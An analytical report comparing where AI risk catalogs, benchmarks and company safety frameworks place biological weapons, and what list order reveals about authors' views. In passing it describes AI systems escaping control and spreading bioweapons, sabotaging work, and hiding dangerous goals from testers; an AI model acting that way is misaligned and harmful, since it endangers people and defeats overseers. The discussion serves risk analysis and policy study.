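NIST (2025) released the second draft on January 15, 2025, and accepted comments until March 15. Five days after the release, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for both documents. The revocation did not withdraw the generative AI profile, and because the profile had always been voluntary, organizations could continue to use it.

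NIST is now revising its general framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), on which the profile is based. A notice on the framework's web page attributes part of the revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists this task alongside building and maintaining national security evaluations of AI.

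The instruction names the framework, not the profile, and CBRN is not among its three topics. If NIST also applied it to the profile, the categories most likely to be affected would be information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. These categories match the three topics only loosely, because information integrity also covers deepfakes and harmful bias also covers differences in how well a model works in various languages.

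Removing all three categories would leave nine, with CBRN still first on the list. The 12 categories appear on the suggested actions 430 times in total, and CBRN accounts for 31 of those, or 7%. Without the three, the total would fall to 296 and CBRN's share would rise to about 10%.

The revised framework may also have a different name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new term.

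### Biological weapons in three other broad lists

Lists used to test models have a more practical purpose than NIST's profile, since someone has to turn each category into questions for a chatbot. AIR 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, is among the most detailed. It draws on 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and it sorts 314 risk categories into four tiers. The top tier has four headings: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

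AIR 2024 places biological weapons under "Weapon Usage & Development", a third-tier category within violence and extremism, which is part of content safety. It places cyberattacks under system and operational risks, so it separates two harms that the MIT repository combines in subdomain 4.2.

A related test, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 prompts for the 314 categories, an average of about 18 each. In a simple average over all prompts, the weight given to weapons prompts would depend on how many categories the compilers had assigned to weapons, and a dangerous answer about a pathogen would count the same as an unwise answer about anything else.

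AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops standard tests for AI. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 12 hazard categories. The category "indiscriminate weapons", which covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, is listed fifth in the published summary, after violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation.

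Both tests measure how a model responds to hazardous requests. A model that knows very little biology but tries to answer could score worse than a highly capable one that refuses. The results are useful to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but they do not measure uplift.

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a catalog for organizations that build or use AI. It sorts risks mainly by where they arise, such as in training data or in a model's output, and has no heading for weapons. The closest entry is "dangerous use", which covers using a model with the sole intention of causing harm. IBM has illustrated this entry with a news report about language models and the planning of biological attacks.

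None of the five lists puts its categories in order of severity:

| List | Number of categories | Position of biological weapons | Grouping | Ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | 12 | First | With chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | None stated, but alphabetical |
| NIST AI 800-1, first draft | 4 named kinds of misuse | First | With chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | None stated, but close to the executive order's |
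| AIR 2024 | 314, in four tiers | In the third tier, under violence and extremism | With other weapons | By topic |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 12 | Fifth | With chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives | None stated |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Several dozen | No heading of their own | With other uses intended to harm people | Mainly by where the risk arises |

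## Where catastrophe-focused documents place engineered pandemics

The order of risks in a catastrophe-focused document is usually no better a guide to severity than the order in a general catalog, even though the smaller harms are left out. Fewer than half of the documents below put biology first, and the order is rarely explained. The reasons given for worrying about biology are more useful, because some of them are directly about severity.

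### Bioterrorism as the first hazard in the 2023 overview

Hendrycks and colleagues list bioterrorism first among the four hazards of malicious use, ahead of the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, mass persuasion and the concentration of power. Malicious use is also the first of their four categories of catastrophe, which they sort by type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, while the AI race is structural, since competition pushes companies and governments to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents, and rogue AIs are an internal problem, in which the systems pursue goals that nobody intended.

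Sorting risks by cause gives little information about their size, and one disaster can have several causes. In the overview's invented story about bioterrorism, a biotechnology startup shares a model with approved researchers, somebody leaks it, and an extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus uses the model to make one that kills millions. The story illustrates malicious use, but it starts with a leak, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among the organizational risks.

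Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for the order of the four categories when they introduce them. They call the growing potential for AI to empower malicious actors "one of the most severe threats humanity will face in the coming decades". That judgment covers all malicious use, including propaganda and surveillance, and "one of" allows for other threats that are equally severe. They also describe losing control of AI, the last category, as a common and serious concern.

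A more likely explanation is that the order suits the readers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a wide audience, and terrorists with a virus are easier to picture than an AI system whose goals slowly change. Their section on such changes is in the last of the four categories, and they describe it as the most speculative.

### More capable people, contagion and weak defenses

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the potential scale of bioterrorism with the Black Death, which they say killed 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion deaths today. They argue that people could engineer a pathogen to be deadlier or more contagious than natural ones. Their figure for the plague is on the high side, since it implies that about half of humanity died. An economics paper quoted in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts the toll at 30% of Europe's population. Either death toll would be large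 enough to count as a catastrophe under any document's criteria for inclusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They expect the number to grow, partly because the cost of gene synthesis (making DNA to order) has halved about every 15 months. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 250 in ten years. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people who have both the skills and the access. They reason that AI assistants could give the skills to far more people and so raise the risk by orders of magnitude.

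A simple formula shows what this reasoning assumes. If N people are able to release a dangerous agent, and each independently has a small probability q of doing so in a given year, then:

chance of at least one release in a year = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 1 in 10 million. The chance is then about 0.3% a year with 30,000 capable people, 3% with 300,000, and 26% with 3 million. Until the risk becomes large, it is roughly proportional to the number of capable people, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

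One weak point the formula exposes is that q may change as N grows. People who need a chatbot to make a pathogen are probably less likely to succeed than trained virologists. But they also have not been through years of supervised laboratory work, which may filter out some dangerous people.

The other weak point is the step from the premise to the conclusion. The premise is about people who have both skills and access, but an AI assistant mainly supplies skills. If AI taught the skills to another 3 million people, and one in 20 of them could get access to the necessary technology, the number with both would rise from 30,000 to 180,000. That is an alarming sixfold increase, but the number with the skills would have risen about a hundredfold. Cheaper gene synthesis narrows the gap between these two increases but doesn't close it. Controlled trials, covered in a later section, test how much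 practical skill a chatbot can give a beginner.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI could help design worse weapons. Their main example is the drug-discovery system that designed chemical agents in 2022. For biology, their 2023 paper extrapolates from AI's success at predicting protein structures to argue that similar methods could produce deadlier and more contagious pathogens.

The last step is that attackers have an advantage over defenders. An infection grows exponentially, so one attack could spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defense. Hendrycks and colleagues note that lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic caused a global recession and still did not prevent millions of deaths. This is good evidence about the defenses of 2020, but it does not show that the advantage is permanent. They also propose measures that would reduce it: monitoring wastewater for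 pathogens, disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, improving protective equipment, and using AI to help detect outbreaks.

The argument as a whole supports the claim that an engineered pandemic could be extremely severe much better than it supports any estimate of likelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues give no probability for an attack. They report that 15 countries are known to have developed biological weapons programs in the twentieth century, but they consider terrorist groups and disturbed individuals a greater danger now. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have so far been rare and caused limited casualties.

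### Two of 37 pages

Bioterrorism gets much less space than its position would suggest. The page counts below come from the overview's table of contents.

| Category in the 2023 overview | Position | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 1st | 7, of which bioterrorism has 2 |
| AI race | 2nd | 12 |
| Organizational risks | 3rd | 9 |
| Rogue AIs | 4th | 9 |

The first category is the shortest. Bioterrorism takes up about 5% of the 37 pages, which is also the weapons subdomain's share of entries in the MIT repository. With the fictional story and the biosecurity proposals included, the total is a little under three pages, or about 7%.

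Hendrycks and colleagues are probably no less worried about pandemics than about competition between companies. The AI race takes up 12 pages partly because it covers autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, unemployment and a long argument about natural selection among AI systems, while readers can grasp the danger of a plague in a paragraph. Bioterrorism is also the only one of the four malicious uses with its own story, which is a better sign of emphasis than the page count.

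### Bioterrorism after great-power competition in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treated AI as a national security problem. It therefore used a different entry rule and covered threats to the security of states, which it divided into threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

The discussion of terrorism covers bioterrorism first and cyberattacks on infrastructure second. It comes after competition between states, which includes AI-enabled "superweapons" that could let one country dominate the rest. Bioterrorism and cyberattacks get about the same space, less than a page each. The abstract reverses their order, with a warning about AI "hackers and virologists."

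The case for biology is mostly the same as in 2023 and again begins with the Tokyo subway attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that some advanced AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. They also mention scientists' warnings about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more explicit than the overview about what sets biology apart. They write that biological agents, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can replicate themselves, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. This is a real argument about severity, although they do not offer it as a reason for the order.

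Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe attackers have the advantage in both biology and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but for different reasons. Defenses against a new pathogen take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water systems are vulnerable because their operators may leave software unpatched for years or decades. The three note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. The weakness of infrastructure is therefore partly a maintenance problem, unlike the lack of a cure for a virus.

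Biological weapons appear a second time, under loss of control. In one scenario, a released AI system takes over robots and uses them to spread several biological weapons so that humans cannot resist it. No human chooses to start this pandemic, so it is not biological misuse in the usual sense. Measuring concern about pandemics only by the bioterrorism heading would miss this scenario, just as searching only the MIT repository's weapons subdomain misses entries on dangerous capabilities.

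### First in Anthropic's policy and last in its risk report

AI companies write safety frameworks to decide which dangers to test for and what to do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every framework published by a leading AI company as of July 2025 mentioned biological risk, which is 100% coverage in the terms used for the MIT repository.

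Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, covers only the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles other dangers, such as political bias and threats to children, through separate rules and research, although some critics say catastrophe lists crowd out present harms.

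The policy sets out four thresholds, and a model that crosses one calls for stronger precautions:

1. The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
2. The model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.
3. The model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly sabotage important work and so make a later catastrophe more likely.
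4. The model could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

Chemical and biological weapons therefore have the first two places and half of the thresholds. Anthropic gives no reason for this order, but it may reflect how soon models were likely to cross each threshold. It does not seem to reflect severity, because the recommended precautions are most demanding at the bottom of the list. For known weapons, a developer should be able to argue that individuals and fairly small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new weapons, the argument has to cover well-funded groups. For automated research, it has to cover teams backed by the most powerful states, and even the developer's own chief executive.

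Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the same four risks in nearly the opposite order:

| Risk | Place in the policy | Place in the February report | Pages in the report | Anthropic's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | 3rd | 1st | 45 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | 4th | 2nd | 5 | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | 1st | 3rd | 17 | Very low but not negligible |
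| New chemical or biological weapons | 2nd | 4th | 7 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

New weapons come last and have only seven pages, yet they have the highest rating of the four, so position and length are poor guides to Anthropic's view of this risk. Sabotage fills 45 pages largely because Anthropic has to show that its model lacks dangerous goals, that it could not hide such goals from testers, and that each of eight possible routes to harm is unlikely.

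The *Risk Report* also explains how Anthropic chose its four risks. The main criterion is high potential damage combined with high likelihood, and Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected harm. AI must also clearly add to the danger from other technologies, and the scenario must be plausible in light of history. Anthropic also considers whether work on one risk would help with others, and whether there would be early warning signs, since prevention matters more if an attack could come without warning.

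By these criteria, pandemics rank high on severity and fairly high on AI's contribution. Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic because the damage could be large enough to make the expected harm substantial even if attempts are rare. As evidence of the potential damage, it cites estimates of the cost of COVID-19, including one of about $16 trillion for the United States.

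The most specific reason these documents give for singling out biology is a comparison with other weapons. Anthropic argues that lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to making chemical and biological weapons, whereas access to materials limits radiological and nuclear ones. AI supplies knowledge, so it should help attackers more with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers chemical weapons less likely than biological ones to cause a catastrophe of comparable scale, because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect them.

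Anthropic had already made a shorter version of this case in 2025, when it wrote that biology was especially concerning because of contagion and because cheaper materials and equipment had weakened barriers that used to protect the public. It placed the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and said that its size was debated inside the company. Because Anthropic sells AI models, it has some interest in appearing careful about them, but it has no obvious reason to choose biology over another frightening subject.

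Definitions can change even within one company. In February, Anthropic described the threat from new weapons as damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May, and the July policy sets it at consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. The new threshold covers more possible attacks, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thinks they have become more likely.

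According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the three main risks in Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, are misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, in that order. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not among the main risks. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

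Anthropic does include cyberattacks when it writes for governments. In a proposal for regulation on its website, it prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, in that order. Automated research is understandably last, since the proposal includes it as something that could amplify the other three.

### Changing orders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

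OpenAI has also changed its order. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, listed cybersecurity first and CBRN threats second, followed by persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists biological and chemical capabilities first, cybersecurity second, and AI self-improvement third.

OpenAI changed the grouping as well as the order. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the category that includes biology, leaving only biology and chemistry. It also stopped tracking persuasion in this framework, which now has three main categories instead of four.

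OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An engineered pandemic fits these criteria well because it would be severe and hard to reverse, and researchers already have ways to measure what models know about biology. A gradual loss of trust in news might also do enormous damage, but it fits less well because it is hard to measure and does not happen at a single moment.

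Biology is on the list because it passes these tests, but cyberattacks have to pass them too, so the tests don't determine its place in the order. OpenAI's order might be alphabetical, if one ignores the "AI" in "AI self-improvement".

The order changes again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists cybersecurity first and CBRN second, followed by harmful manipulation and loss of control.

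The California law behind that framework sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's voluntary framework. It covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Many cyberattacks, chemical attacks or accidents could qualify. Few dangers other than a pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of control over AI would kill as many people as COVID-19, which caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths by one estimate that Anthropic quotes. Biology stands out more in documents with a higher threshold because fewer other dangers meet it.

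Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model, without extra precautions, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, in alphabetical order like the risks in NIST's generative AI profile. The third version, from September 2025, starts with three kinds of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), followed by research by AI, then misalignment. Biological risk, now part of CBRN, has moved from second place to first, but the three kinds of misuse are again in alphabetical order.

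### CBRN as one of four risks in the EU code

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale.

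This criterion is broader than the companies' criteria, since it includes fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of deaths. The code nevertheless lists only four risks that developers who sign this chapter must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. CBRN is listed first, but all four are compulsory, and developers must also look for other systemic risks in their own models.

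The Act's introductory text mentions CBRN among the dangers that "international approaches" have identified, along with control problems and offensive cyber capabilities. The EU's drafters thus relied partly on an existing consensus when they chose CBRN, and the AI companies had contributed to that consensus. All five documents feature biology, but these are not independent judgments if the writers have been reading one another's work.

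### Documents that put biology lower

Three well-known documents show that a focus on severe harm does not guarantee biology a place at the top.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other organizations, is the closest of the three to a company framework. It covers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test for. Weapons acquisition is fifth, after cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and political strategy. Its description includes a biological weapon as an example, but the category covers weapons in general.

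Fifth place makes sense for weapons acquisition in a list of what models can do, because deception and persuasion could help an AI system or a human criminal in many plots, while weapons acquisition is closer to one harm. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Shevlane and colleagues worried less about pandemics than about political strategy.

In 2023, AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, published *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*. It covers harms to society as a whole, up to human extinction. A decision tree sorts these harms into six types by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant to cause it. The first four types involve no intention to harm, such as AI whose effects are bigger or worse than its makers expected. The fifth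 is criminal weaponization, and the sixth is weaponization by states.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy has no separate category for biological weapons. A terrorist's pathogen would belong to the fifth type and a government's to the sixth. Critch and Russell think criminal misuse of AI is easy to imagine, so they skip the kind of story they use to illustrate less obvious risks and give only a brief example, a delivery drone carrying explosives. A risk can therefore get little space because authors consider it obvious.

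The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is only partly focused on catastrophe, since Bengio and colleagues select risks for being at the frontier of AI and include some that are not catastrophic. They discuss eight risks, grouped into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Biological and chemical risks are fourth overall and last of the four malicious uses, after criminal content, influence and manipulation, and cyberattacks. The order within malicious use seems to run from harms that are already common, such as scams and fake images, to one that is still mostly a possibility. If so, biology is last because it has fewer known cases, not because an attack would be less severe.

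Biology, or the category that contains it, comes first in six of 15 documents, counting the earlier and later versions described above. The table covers the 11 most informative documents. "Space" means the number of pages where that count is useful, and the number of headings otherwise.

| Document | Entry rule | Position of biology | Space | Stated reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 overview | Devastation for vast numbers of people, or existential risk | First hazard in the first of four categories | About 2 of 37 pages | None with the list; categories follow type of cause |
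| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Threats to national security | First kind of terrorism, after competition between states | Less than a page | None with the list |
| Anthropic, policy, July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilization of global systems | First and second of four thresholds, with chemical weapons | Two of four thresholds | None |
| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, February 2026 | High expected damage and a clear role for AI, among other criteria | Third and fourth of four risks, with chemical weapons | 24 of 74 pages | None with the list; reasons for the selection only |
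| OpenAI, second framework, 2025 | Plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | First of three, with chemical weapons | One of three tracked categories | None with the list |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Legal definitions in California and the EU | Second of four, within CBRN | One of four named risks | None with the list |
| Google DeepMind, third framework, 2025 | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm | First of three kinds of misuse, within CBRN | One of three kinds of misuse | None with the list |
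| EU code of practice, 2025 | Systemic risk under the AI Act | First of four, within CBRN | One of four compulsory risks | None with the list |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Tens of thousands of deaths or comparable damage | Fifth of nine, within weapons acquisition | One of nine capabilities | None with the list |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Harm to society as a whole | Fifth and sixth of six, within weaponization | No heading of its own | Follows a decision tree about accountability |
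| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI | Fourth of eight, with chemical risks | One of eight risk sections | None with the list |

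## What a list's form shows about its authors and does to its readers

Biology comes first in six of the 15 catastrophe-focused documents, but hardly any of the 15 explain their order. Readers therefore often have to infer from a list's form how severe its authors consider an engineered pandemic. That inference is sound only if the form would probably have been different had the authors judged the severity differently.

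### A test for inferring belief from form

Statisticians measure the strength of this kind of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the feature if the authors consider biology the gravest risk) ÷ (chance of the feature if they do not)

A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally likely either way, so it is not evidence for either view. NIST's alphabetical list, for example, would start with CBRN whatever the agency thought of that risk, so both chances are 100% and the ratio is 1.

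When authors freely choose the order of a list, putting a risk first is some evidence that they consider it the gravest. Suppose, for illustration, that writers who consider biology the gravest of four risks put it first half the time, since some of them prefer to open with a more familiar danger, and that other writers put it first 20% of the time. Readers should then multiply the odds they would have given before seeing the list by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 3 (a 25% chance) that the authors consider biology the gravest ends with odds of 2.5 to 3, or about 45%. This is a substantial increase, but the reader should still think it slightly more likely that the authors hold some other view.

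Outsiders often can't tell whether a list's order was chosen freely or set by a rule such as alphabetical order. Google DeepMind's three kinds of misuse are in alphabetical order, but three items in random order would be alphabetical one time in six. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the alphabet decided the order, the two probabilities in the formula become 75% and 60%, and their ratio drops to 1.25.

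Counting documents helps less than one might expect, because every list that puts biology lower is evidence in the other direction. With the same invented figures, a lower place has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. If the 15 documents were independent evidence of one shared view, their combined ratio would be:

2.5⁶ × 0.625⁹ ≈ 3.6

Raising the 20% to 30%, however, lowers the combined ratio to about 1.0, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured. The documents also aren't independent of one another.

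### Position, count share, space and grouping

Two Anthropic documents come close to a direct test of whether a risk's position in a list reflects how severe the company thinks it is. The February 2026 risk report and the July 2026 policy cover the same four risks in nearly opposite orders. Anthropic gave no sign that its view of their relative severity had reversed in those five months, so at least one of the orders probably has another cause, such as the document's purpose.

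When an author reorders their own list, the change is a little more informative than a single list, because somebody had to decide to make it. OpenAI moved biology to first place in 2025, but this is a weak example because the company changed the category's contents at the same time.

Count share is not evidence of the views of the people who compiled the MIT repository, because they took their entries from other people's documents. They would have found the same 5% in the weapons subdomain even if they had feared pandemics more than anything else. The share might weakly reflect the views of the people who wrote those documents.

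Coverage is better evidence, especially when a topic is missing. Suppose that 95% of writers who consider biology the gravest risk mention it in a general list, and that 60% of other writers do. The first group is then about 1.6 times as likely to mention biology, so a mention is weak evidence that a writer holds that view. But the first group is only one eighth as likely to omit it, so an omission is fairly strong evidence that the writer does not. This holds only if the list's criteria would have admitted the topic. Even then there are exceptions, such as Critch and Russell, who say little about criminal misuse because they find it easy to imagine.

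Their case also shows why the length of a discussion is hard to interpret. Authors may write more about a risk because it worries them, or less because they think the danger is obvious. If the second habit is common enough, a long discussion could even be evidence that the authors are less worried about the risk.

How a list groups harms probably shows more about how its authors think AI contributes to them than about how severe they think the harms are. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the category that includes biology. It more likely did so for the reason Anthropic gives, that AI adds less to the nuclear threat, than because it considered nuclear weapons a minor harm.

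### The entry rule as a minimum

The entry rule is arguably the strongest of the five signals, because some authors use it to state a threshold of severity explicitly. OpenAI, for example, sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage, whereas readers have to guess what the order of a list means.

The strength of the signal depends on the question. Suppose a reader wants to know whether OpenAI thinks an AI-assisted biological attack could plausibly kill thousands of people, or only a few dozen. Under this rule, a company would almost certainly include biology if it held the first view and almost certainly leave it out if it held the second. If the chances of inclusion are 95% and 5%, the likelihood ratio is 19, far higher than any ratio a reader could get from biology being listed first.

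A risk's inclusion on OpenAI's list shows that it met the minimum for entry, but is almost no evidence of how far above that minimum it ranks. Biology and cyberattacks are both on the list. A company that considered biology ten times worse than cyberattacks would have included both, and so would a company that considered biology only just bad enough to include.

A minimum severity for inclusion shows what a list's authors think only if they set it themselves. The thresholds in OpenAI's governance framework, for example, reflect the judgment of legislators in California and the European Union. A company could also decide to test for biological risks first and then write criteria that biology will meet. The criteria would still be a sincere statement that the harm is severe, but they wouldn't be the reason biology is on the list.

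A low threshold for inclusion, or none, is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because the same people could write a comprehensive catalog for product teams one year and an overview of catastrophes the next without changing their views.

### Other reasons for biology's place

A likelihood ratio falls toward 1 whenever something other than severity would have produced the same result. At least six other factors could explain the rank of biological misuse, and they don't all apply to the same documents.

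Legal mandates explain much of the place CBRN weapons have in official documents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute and the drafters of the EU code both worked from legal texts that already included them. But the mandates don't explain why those texts included them. Severity is an obvious reason, though not necessarily the reason for listing them first.

The intended audience matters more for independent writers. The 2023 overview, written for the general public, put bioterrorism first. When Hendrycks wrote with Schmidt and Wang for people concerned with national security, bioterrorism came after competition between states, though the argument about biology had barely changed. The change in co-authors could also explain the new order, but it fits the idea that writers open with what their readers already care about.

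Vividness has the best experimental support of the six. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine an example, a shortcut psychologists call availability. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many.

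Newspapers had a similar bias. When Combs and Slovic counted stories in two American papers, they found about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. Even after adjusting for the true frequency of each cause, the correlation between people's estimates of deaths and the number of deaths the papers reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues are careful about which caused the other, since editors may print what readers already consider important.

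One of their examples, close to the subject of this report, is recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists combine from different organisms). In the 1970s, leading researchers in the field drew public attention to the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms, and soon regretted it. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and much of the debate overlooked the fact that the dangers were hypothetical. Talking about an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, which can make it seem more likely whatever the evidence indicates.

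Vividness can also lead people to underestimate biological risk. Slovic and colleagues quote research on people who live and work on flood plains, where the most recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. COVID-19 could have both effects. Remembering it makes another pandemic easy to picture, but may also make people treat several million deaths as the worst case. A much deadlier engineered pathogen would be outside anyone's experience.

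Ease of testing helps explain why AI companies include biology in their lists. OpenAI, for example, tracks only risks it can measure. Some equally severe harms may be missing from their lists because nobody knows how to test for them. But ease of testing can't explain why biology comes before cybersecurity, which is also measurable.

The availability of countermeasures could affect the order in two ways. A writer who wants governments to act has a reason to lead with a problem that has practical remedies, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several for biology. Biology's prominence would then reflect its usefulness in making the case for action. But an attack also does more damage when countermeasures are lacking, so an author may give biology prominence because they judge the harm to be more severe.

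Sorting by cause explains the order of the main categories in the 2023 overview and in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, but not the order within a category. Something else must explain why bioterrorism comes first among the four malicious uses. Audience, vividness and severity are all plausible explanations, and the list would look the same under each.

### Equal treatment as a weighting

A defender of catastrophe-focused lists could reply that comprehensive catalogs are not neutral either. Giving engineered pandemics and plagiarized essays one line each in effect weights them equally, which is a strange choice for harms that may differ by a factor of a million. On this view, compilers who decline to rank harms still imply a ranking that they haven't defended.

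The reply is right that a list's form affects its readers, but wrong that it shows what its authors believe. If the purpose was to make sure that nobody forgot anything, a compiler who thinks pandemics are a million times worse than plagiarism would produce the same flat list as one who thinks they are equally bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the flat form is almost no evidence of which view the compiler holds.

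The weights take effect when someone uses the list to calculate a score or divide up work. A simple average over the prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 would apply them, and an auditor who spends one day on each of NIST's 12 risks gives CBRN a twelfth of the time. Neither the compilers nor the auditor has to believe that the risks are equal, so how a list affects its users is a separate question from what its authors believe. Psychologists have studied that effect since the 1970s, although with topics such as cars and weather rather than AI.

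### Missing branches and divided categories

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when a list leaves things out. According to Slovic and colleagues, the researchers showed students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that fails to start. The full version had six branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with only three of the six branches plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

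People who saw a shortened diagram should have put the missing causes under "all other problems", but mostly they didn't. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | People | Missing branches | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with full allowance for the missing branches | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
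| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The figures for the full diagram come from separate groups of 93 students and 13 mechanics. The missing share went mainly to the branches still shown. Among students whose diagram omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

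Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics restored about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened diagram. Still, the groups were small, and professional mechanics should have remembered the ignition without a diagram.

If the same is true of AI risks, each kind of document leads its readers to neglect different risks. Someone who learns about AI from the four compulsory risks in the EU code will probably give too little weight to discrimination and privacy. Someone who relies on IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which has no heading for weapons, may forget about pathogens. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all, so an incomplete list might lower a reader's estimate of the total danger.

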